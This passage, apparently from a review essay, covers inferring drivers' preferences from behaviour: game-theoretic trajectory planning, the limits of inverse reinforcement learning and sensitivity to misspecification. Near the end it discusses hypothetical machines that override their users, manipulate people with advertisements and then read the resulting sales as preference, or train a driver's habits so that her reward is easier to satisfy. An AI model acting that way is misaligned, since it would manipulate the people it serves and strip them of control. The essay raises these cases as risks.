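*A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* used demonstrations from simulation, which it lists as a limitation. Its tests include a motorway merge, and it cites INTERACTION, a collection of recorded traffic, but it did not use those recordings.

The method combines a neural network with a feedback game. The network takes in each vehicle's last second of motion and, where available, a map, and produces the weights of its cost function. Training uses the maximum-entropy likelihood, with 30 simulated alternatives for each of 500 demonstrations. The game then adds a penalty that pulls each player towards a reference strategy, more strongly when the player is close to an obstacle or another player.

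The table shows two of the tests, with 50 trials each. In one, five cars negotiated a merge. In the other, four players swapped places without hitting each other.

| Method | Position error, merge | Collisions, merge | Position error, four players | Collisions, four players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full framework | 11.03 | 0 | 3.21 | 2 |
| Earlier feedback game with a constant pull | 13.20 | 2 | 3.27 | 3 |
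| Open-loop game | 16.09 | 3 | 7.25 | 6 |
| No game, others at constant velocity | 15.26 | 6 | 5.22 | 2 |

Even here, solving a game did not guarantee accuracy, and solving the wrong kind of game can evidently be worse than solving none. In the merge, the planner that solved an open-loop game had half as many collisions as the planner without a game, but its position error was no smaller. With four players and with twenty, it had more collisions and a larger position error than the planner without a game.

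The full framework did best in the merge, but the comparison may favour it. Its solver starts its search from a demonstrated trajectory, and if the tests were also run this way, that would help it stay close to the demonstrations. The reported errors in the weights are hard to interpret because some are above 6, while the paper's formula gives a maximum of 2.

In the hardware test, two small wheeled robots and one person swapped places and crossed paths. The calculation took 35 milliseconds per step, which is fast enough to run on a robot, but the test doesn't show whether the inferred weights describe drivers.

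### What an explicit objective adds to direct prediction

A neural network can learn to predict trajectories from recordings without inferring road users' objectives. If it predicts more accurately than a model that does infer them, the inference needs a justification other than predictive accuracy.

Khakpour and colleagues roughly compare their game's accuracy with that of learned models. Over six seconds, the game's predictions were off by 3.02 metres on average. They cite errors of 3.69 to 4.61 metres for learned models that make a single forecast on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Over three seconds, the game's error was 0.91 metres, compared with 1.71 metres for a learned model on another dataset, Argoverse.

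These figures don't show that the game is better, and Khakpour and colleagues call them only comparable. The cars in Washington were moving slowly, which keeps errors small. The game also had each car's route as an input, while the learned models had to predict whether a car would turn. However, the learned models had data on each car's earlier motion, while the game had only its state at the start.

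The stronger argument for objectives concerns how cars react to each other and to new situations. Rahmani and colleagues note that a typical prediction network learns as a passive observer. Its developers score it by how far its predicted path is from the recorded one, which doesn't test how the car would react to something new. Networks that forecast each car separately can predict two cars in the same spot at the same time. Imitation models do react to other cars, but once a simulation departs from the recordings, they may face situations unlike any in their training data, and their small errors can build up.

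Some remedies for that weakness need no explicit objective. In *adversarial imitation*, one network drives in a simulator while a second learns to distinguish its driving from human driving, and the first improves until the second can no longer tell them apart. Rahmani and colleagues report that this produced more realistic lane keeping and car following on the NGSIM motorway data than plain imitation, especially over longer runs. The driving network gets practice recovering from its own mistakes, which plain imitation seems to lack.

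One version of the adversarial method does recover a reward function, and its developers designed it so that the reward would carry over to vehicles that respond differently to their controls. But Rahmani and colleagues warn that rewards learned from driving may not carry over to roads with a different layout or traffic density. If so, inferring objectives fails where it would be most useful, since its main promised advantage is that people keep wanting the same things when circumstances change. It may well be that drivers still want the same things, but the features, fitted on one kind of road, no longer represent those wants properly.

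An explicit objective has a clearer advantage when somebody wants to change a model's behaviour. Khakpour and colleagues could make their simulated drivers more careful by raising one number, the conflict weight, and could roughly predict the effect. A large network has no single parameter that corresponds to caution. However, the weight can be useful without being a true measure of anyone's caution. It helped prevent crashes even though the recordings had hardly determined its value.

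The objective also doesn't have to come from drivers. Rahmani and colleagues describe a system from Waymo, a developer of automated cars, that first learned by imitating people and then improved with a reward signal, using data from over 100,000 miles of real driving. The reward made the system significantly more robust in difficult situations by correcting what it had learned from people, and nobody had to work out what those people wanted.

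A direct comparison would need a learned model, and Khakpour and colleagues' five models did not include one. Researchers could train one on the same 819 vehicles with the same route information, although 819 vehicles may be too few for a neural network. The more informative test would then be at an intersection that none of the models had seen, preferably one without traffic lights, where drivers come close enough to each other to show how much they mind being close.

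## What driving shows about inferring values from behaviour

Suppose a driver regularly follows 30 metres behind the car ahead at 108 km/h, a time gap of one second. She may know how close she is and not mind. She may want a gap of 60 metres and think she has one, because she perceives distances as twice what they are. Or she may have picked up the habit years ago in city traffic and never thought about it since.

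Recordings at other speeds wouldn't show whether a driver is careless or misjudges distance. A driver who wants a two-second gap but sees every distance as twice its real length keeps a one-second gap at any speed, and so does a careless driver who wants one second and sees distances correctly. In general, a driver who wants a gap of g metres and sees each distance as m times its true length keeps a gap of g/m metres, and the recordings show only that ratio.

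Behaviour results from what a person values, what she believes and how she chooses. Inverse methods usually assume the beliefs and the way of choosing, then solve for the values. Any error in those assumptions can distort the inferred values, as it did when an observer ignored the merging drivers' mistaken beliefs about each other.

### Splitting behaviour into values and rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer who assumes neither a person's values nor their way of choosing cannot infer the two together. They call the way of choosing a *planner*. It takes a reward function and returns a policy, which is an action for every situation. The planner therefore includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy perfectly and has to find a planner and a reward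 function that together produce it.

Our driver's policy is to brake when the gap is under 30 metres and accelerate when it is over 30. At least three pairs produce this policy:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Always picks the best action | Highest at 30 metres |
| Always picks the worst action | Lowest at 30 metres |
| Follows a fixed rule and ignores the reward | Zero everywhere |

In fact, every possible reward function fits, because some planner ignores it and returns her policy anyway.

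The ambiguity theorems described earlier took the choice rule as given, so observing a driver in more situations could narrow down her objective, but it doesn't help here. Suppose her car starts to display the true distance, and she drops back to 60 metres. She might have misjudged the gap before, or she might have wanted 30 metres all along and dropped back only because the display intimidated her. The first explanation is the natural one, but to prefer it we have to assume that people generally use accurate information to get what they want.

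When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Any such program can also generate the policy, by running the planner on the reward, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The fixed-rule pair needs only the shortest program for the policy and a few extra instructions, so it is always close to the simplest explanation. The driver who always picks the worst action is nearly as simple as the one who always picks the best, because the two programs differ only by a couple of minus signs.

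A sensible explanation probably takes a longer program, because it would have to specify details such as how much this driver misjudges distances and whether fog makes those errors worse. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would also have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

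They offer this last step as a conjecture, and program length depends on the programming language. But the problem of the reversed reward doesn't depend on the conjecture, because in any reasonable language we can't use simplicity to tell whether the driver wants a gap of 30 metres or wants to avoid one.

If a machine acting for her accepts every reward function that fits her behaviour, then whatever it does, its loss under at least one of them will be at least half the worst possible loss. Nobody seriously believes that she hates 30 metres and constantly fails to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we rule this out using *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable. We can't get these beliefs from observation alone. They compare this to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without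 further premises.

### Where the missing assumptions could come from

People often agree when they judge what others want and what mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions, which an inference method could build in. Driving researchers already do this on a small scale. A researcher who forbids negative weights on speed error, as Siebinga and colleagues considered doing, assumes that no driver wants to miss their own desired speed.

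Psychology can supply more detailed assumptions. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known biases and tested how well an observer could infer their rewards. In one test, a driver had to merge between two cars. The driver had one of four possible reward functions and planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead.

With a horizon of 7 steps, the driver behaved much the same under all four reward functions. Even with the correct model, the observer typically gave the true reward function a probability of only 25%, which is no better than guessing. With a horizon of 3 steps, the probability rose to 50%. A short-sighted driver can therefore reveal more about what she wants, provided the observer knows that she is short-sighted. The example is rather artificial, though, because short-sighted drivers with a strong preference for speed revealed it by leaving the road to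 overtake the car in front, while all the others merged.

In Chan and colleagues' work, an observer that treated biased people as rational apart from random errors sometimes did worse than if it had kept its initial guess. In many of their simpler simulations, however, the observer only needed to get the type of bias right. If it knew that a person was short-sighted, but not by how much, it still did better than if it assumed random errors.

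A researcher who doesn't know which biases to expect could try to learn them from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. An observer who assumes the student's errors are random can't tell that he underestimated the work. An observer who assumes he overvalues the near future might conclude that he enjoys writing at night.

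To learn how a person plans, Shah and colleagues assume that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't rule out someone who always picks the worst action, so they add another assumption. In one version, they assume they know what the person wants in some of the tasks. They train a neural network to imitate the person's planning in those tasks, then search for the rewards that best explain the person's behaviour in the others. In the other version, they assume that the person is close to optimal in every task.

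They tested both versions on simulated people navigating a grid. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network planned much less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting losses far outweighed the gains. Better networks might reduce those losses, but an extra assumption would still be needed. In driving, the first version requires trips on which the researcher already knows what the driver wants.

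Evidence other than behaviour could also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and think that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confident manner that he has the better hand. These opposite motives lead to the same action. If we could inspect her decision procedure, we might find that she estimated her chances from the cards and called because they were good, which would suggest that she wants the money. But we would first have to identify which part of her brain activity represents "chance of winning", which also takes assumptions.

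We could ask our driver what she values. Her answer would be useful, but it is also behaviour, and she may not want to admit that she tailgates. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

### How wrong the choice model can be

No choice model will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines which errors do little harm when the observer has unlimited data and places no restrictions on the reward function. The table shows what the inferred reward is still guaranteed to get right.

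| What the observer gets wrong | What remains correct |
|---|---|
| How random the driver's choices are | The ranking of all possible policies |
| Which mistakes she makes, if her best action is still her most frequent | The best policy |
| Assumes that she is perfect, but she isn't | No guarantee |
| How much she discounts the future | No guarantee |
| What her actions are likely to lead to | No guarantee |

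The first two rows apply to an observer who uses the Boltzmann-rational model, in which an action's probability rises exponentially with its value. To see what the second row leaves open, suppose a driver stuck behind a truck overtakes 80% of the time, tailgates 15% and follows at a distance 5%. She likes overtaking best and tailgating least, but sometimes tailgates out of habit. The observer correctly infers that she likes overtaking best, but wrongly infers that she prefers tailgating to following at a distance, because she does it more often. A car that acted on this inference would overtake when it could, as she would want, but would tailgate when the left lane was blocked, which is the option she likes least.

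The strict conditions in the bottom two rows matter even when a nearly correct reward would be good enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error in the inferred reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Even an arbitrarily small mistake about the discount factor or the outcomes of actions can produce an error of at least 0.5 for some reward functions, which means that the true and inferred rewards are almost unrelated.

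Slightly misjudging how often a driver takes each action can be just as bad. Suppose she is almost indifferent between two lanes and picks the left one 50.25% of the time. If the observer records 49.75%, the inferred preference is for the right lane instead. Their scale ignores the overall strength of preferences, so this is the largest possible error on it, even though it would hardly affect a prediction.

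As before, a short list of features may exclude these worst cases. Suppose pulling out has a one-off cost of k for our driver and then gains her b for every second that follows. With a discount factor of γ per second, she is indifferent when

k = b·(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = b·γ/(1 − γ)

If she pulls out half the time, an observer can treat her as indifferent and calculate k/b. The correct ratio is 9 if γ is 0.9. An observer who assumes 0.91 gets 10.1, while one who assumes 0.95 gets 19 and thinks she minds pulling out about twice as much as she does. With only two unknown quantities, a small mistake about γ has a small effect. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but the true reward must still be among those allowed.

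Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They also construct small biases that cause very large errors, but these biases affect exactly the actions that the observer happens to record, which is unlikely in practice. Under further assumptions, they prove that

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × error in the choice model

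The error in the choice model is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The number c measures how sharply the probability of the observed actions curves as the weights change. If c is large, improving the choice model reliably improves the inferred weights.

For example, suppose a driver chooses between two options that differ by 1 in a single feature, and her true weight on that feature is 1. The model predicts that she takes the better option 73% of the time, but because of a bias she takes it only 70% of the time. The observer then infers a weight of 0.85, which is close enough for most purposes. Now suppose the options differ by only 0.1. The model predicts 52.5%, but the bias lowers the actual rate to 49.5%. The observer infers a weight of −0.2 and concludes that she prefers the worse option. The choice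 model was wrong by three percentage points both times, but c was about 80 times smaller in the second case.

Hong and colleagues tested simulated biases in grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, and used recordings of real people. Small errors in the choice model did not lead to large errors in the inferred rewards. But their theorem requires that the data determine a unique set of weights and that c be above zero in every situation. An empty road violates the second condition, because the weight on closeness has no effect there. The bound is therefore least useful for weights that the recordings barely determine, such as the weight on avoiding crossing traffic in Washington.

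### The same problem in economics

Economists study similar questions with *dynamic discrete choice* models, in which a person repeatedly picks from a short list of actions and takes the future into account. Rawat and Rust describe the goal as inferring, from a person's choices, their rewards, their beliefs about each action's consequences, and their discount factor. The standard model gives the same exponential formula for choice probabilities as maximum-entropy methods, but economists interpret it differently.

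Suppose our driver pulls out from behind trucks 73% of the time. In the economists' version, she always does what is best for her, and she stays behind the other 27% of the time for reasons the observer can't see, such as low sun in her mirror. In machine learning, the formula usually represents mistakes or a taste for variety. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about variety for its own sake. Both interpretations predict 73%, but they imply different behaviour for a car that drives on her behalf. The car should always pull out if staying behind was a mistake, but if she had a reason, the car needs to find out what the reason was and stay behind whenever it applies.

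The economists' version also makes a questionable assumption, that a driver's hidden reasons are unrelated from one decision to the next once the recorded situation is taken into account. Hidden reasons can persist, as when a child asleep in the back seat may affect every lane change for an hour.

To separate preferences from beliefs, economists often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. In an earlier example, pulling out was worth −2 on average where drivers closed the gap 10% of the time and −6 where they closed it half the time, while staying behind the truck was worth −3. Suppose the true figure is 10% but our driver believes it is half, so she stays. An observer who assumes she knows the true probability would wrongly conclude that staying behind is worth more than −2 to her. Rational expectations are more plausible for everyday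 encounters, which drivers practise often, than for rare ones.

Economists also use inferred preferences to judge whether a policy makes people better off. The Danish study of car taxes forecast how many cars people would buy under a lower tax, and it also claimed that most Danes would be better off. If the government changed the tax, economists could check the forecast against sales, but they couldn't check the second claim that way because it depends on whether the inferred preferences are what people really want.

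### Predicting a driver or acting for her

Inferred objectives in driving have the same two uses. A vehicle merging in front of the tailgating driver has to predict that she keeps a 30-metre gap. Its prediction will be equally good whether its model attributes the gap to carelessness, misjudged distances or habit, at least until something changes her behaviour.

Her own automated car has to choose a gap for her. If she is careless, she would be content with 30 metres. If she misjudges distances, she wants 60. If she acts out of habit, her driving reveals very little about what she would choose on reflection. If the car can't determine which explanation is right, it should probably keep 60 metres, because following too closely can cause a crash, which is worse than the nuisance of a large gap.

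Another reason to keep 60 metres, even if the car is certain that she doesn't mind 30, is that the people in the car ahead share the risk and have not agreed to it. An inferred objective can therefore accurately describe what somebody wants and still be a bad one for a machine to pursue.

Correcting a person's mistakes is also risky. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that a robot that best served human preferences "would take control away from an irrational human". If our driver's car infers that she misjudges distances, it has a reason to brake even while she is pressing the accelerator. She would want this if the inference is right, but if she likes driving close, the car is overruling her and mistakenly treating that as help.

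A machine may also change the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the sales that people like the product. Similarly, a car that sounds an alarm at every lane change might teach its owner to stay behind trucks, then infer that she doesn't care about speed. Even if the car assigns a low probability to this being her real preference, the alarms may still raise its expected reward, because a driver who doesn't care about speed is easy to satisfy.

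### Is driving a favourable case?

Skalse and Abate think ambiguity and misspecification can't realistically be eliminated, "except possibly in very narrow domains". Motorway driving is about as narrow as everyday behaviour gets. A driver controls the car with a steering wheel and pedals, a few features cover much of what she seems to care about, and the car's physics are well known. Most people would also accept some strong normative assumptions, for example that drivers don't want to crash.

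Short horizons also help, because they make the inferred cost less sensitive to the assumed discount factor. In the earlier example, pulling out brought benefits indefinitely, and assuming a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.9 roughly doubled the inferred cost. If the benefits last only five seconds, the same mistake gives an inferred cost of 4.3b instead of 3.7b, an error of 17%. Many encounters on the road last about that long, but some manoeuvres bring their benefits much later, like squeezing into a slow lane to get past a distant truck.

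The evidence from real traffic is less encouraging. In the German lane changes, the short list of features apparently left out what drivers respond to. In Washington, the weight that prevents crashes came from the researchers' judgement about how safe simulated drivers should be.

Practice makes drivers' beliefs about common situations more accurate, but it also makes much of their driving routine, so habit becomes a more likely explanation for any particular gap. Traffic rules also make values harder to infer. A driver who waits at a red light on an empty street at night may respect the law, fear a fine or be acting out of habit. Her waiting is easy to predict, but it is weak evidence of how much she values safety.

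Driving has the advantage that researchers can measure some of a driver's beliefs separately. They could park a car 30 metres in front of our driver and ask her how far away it is. If she says 60, she probably misjudges the gap on the motorway too, although judging distance at 108 km/h may be harder. An eye-tracking camera could show whether she looked in the mirror before she decided not to pull out. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies to both measurements, because interpreting them requires assumptions about how people use what they see. But those assumptions are fairly modest, and researchers can test whether they improve predictions for other drivers.
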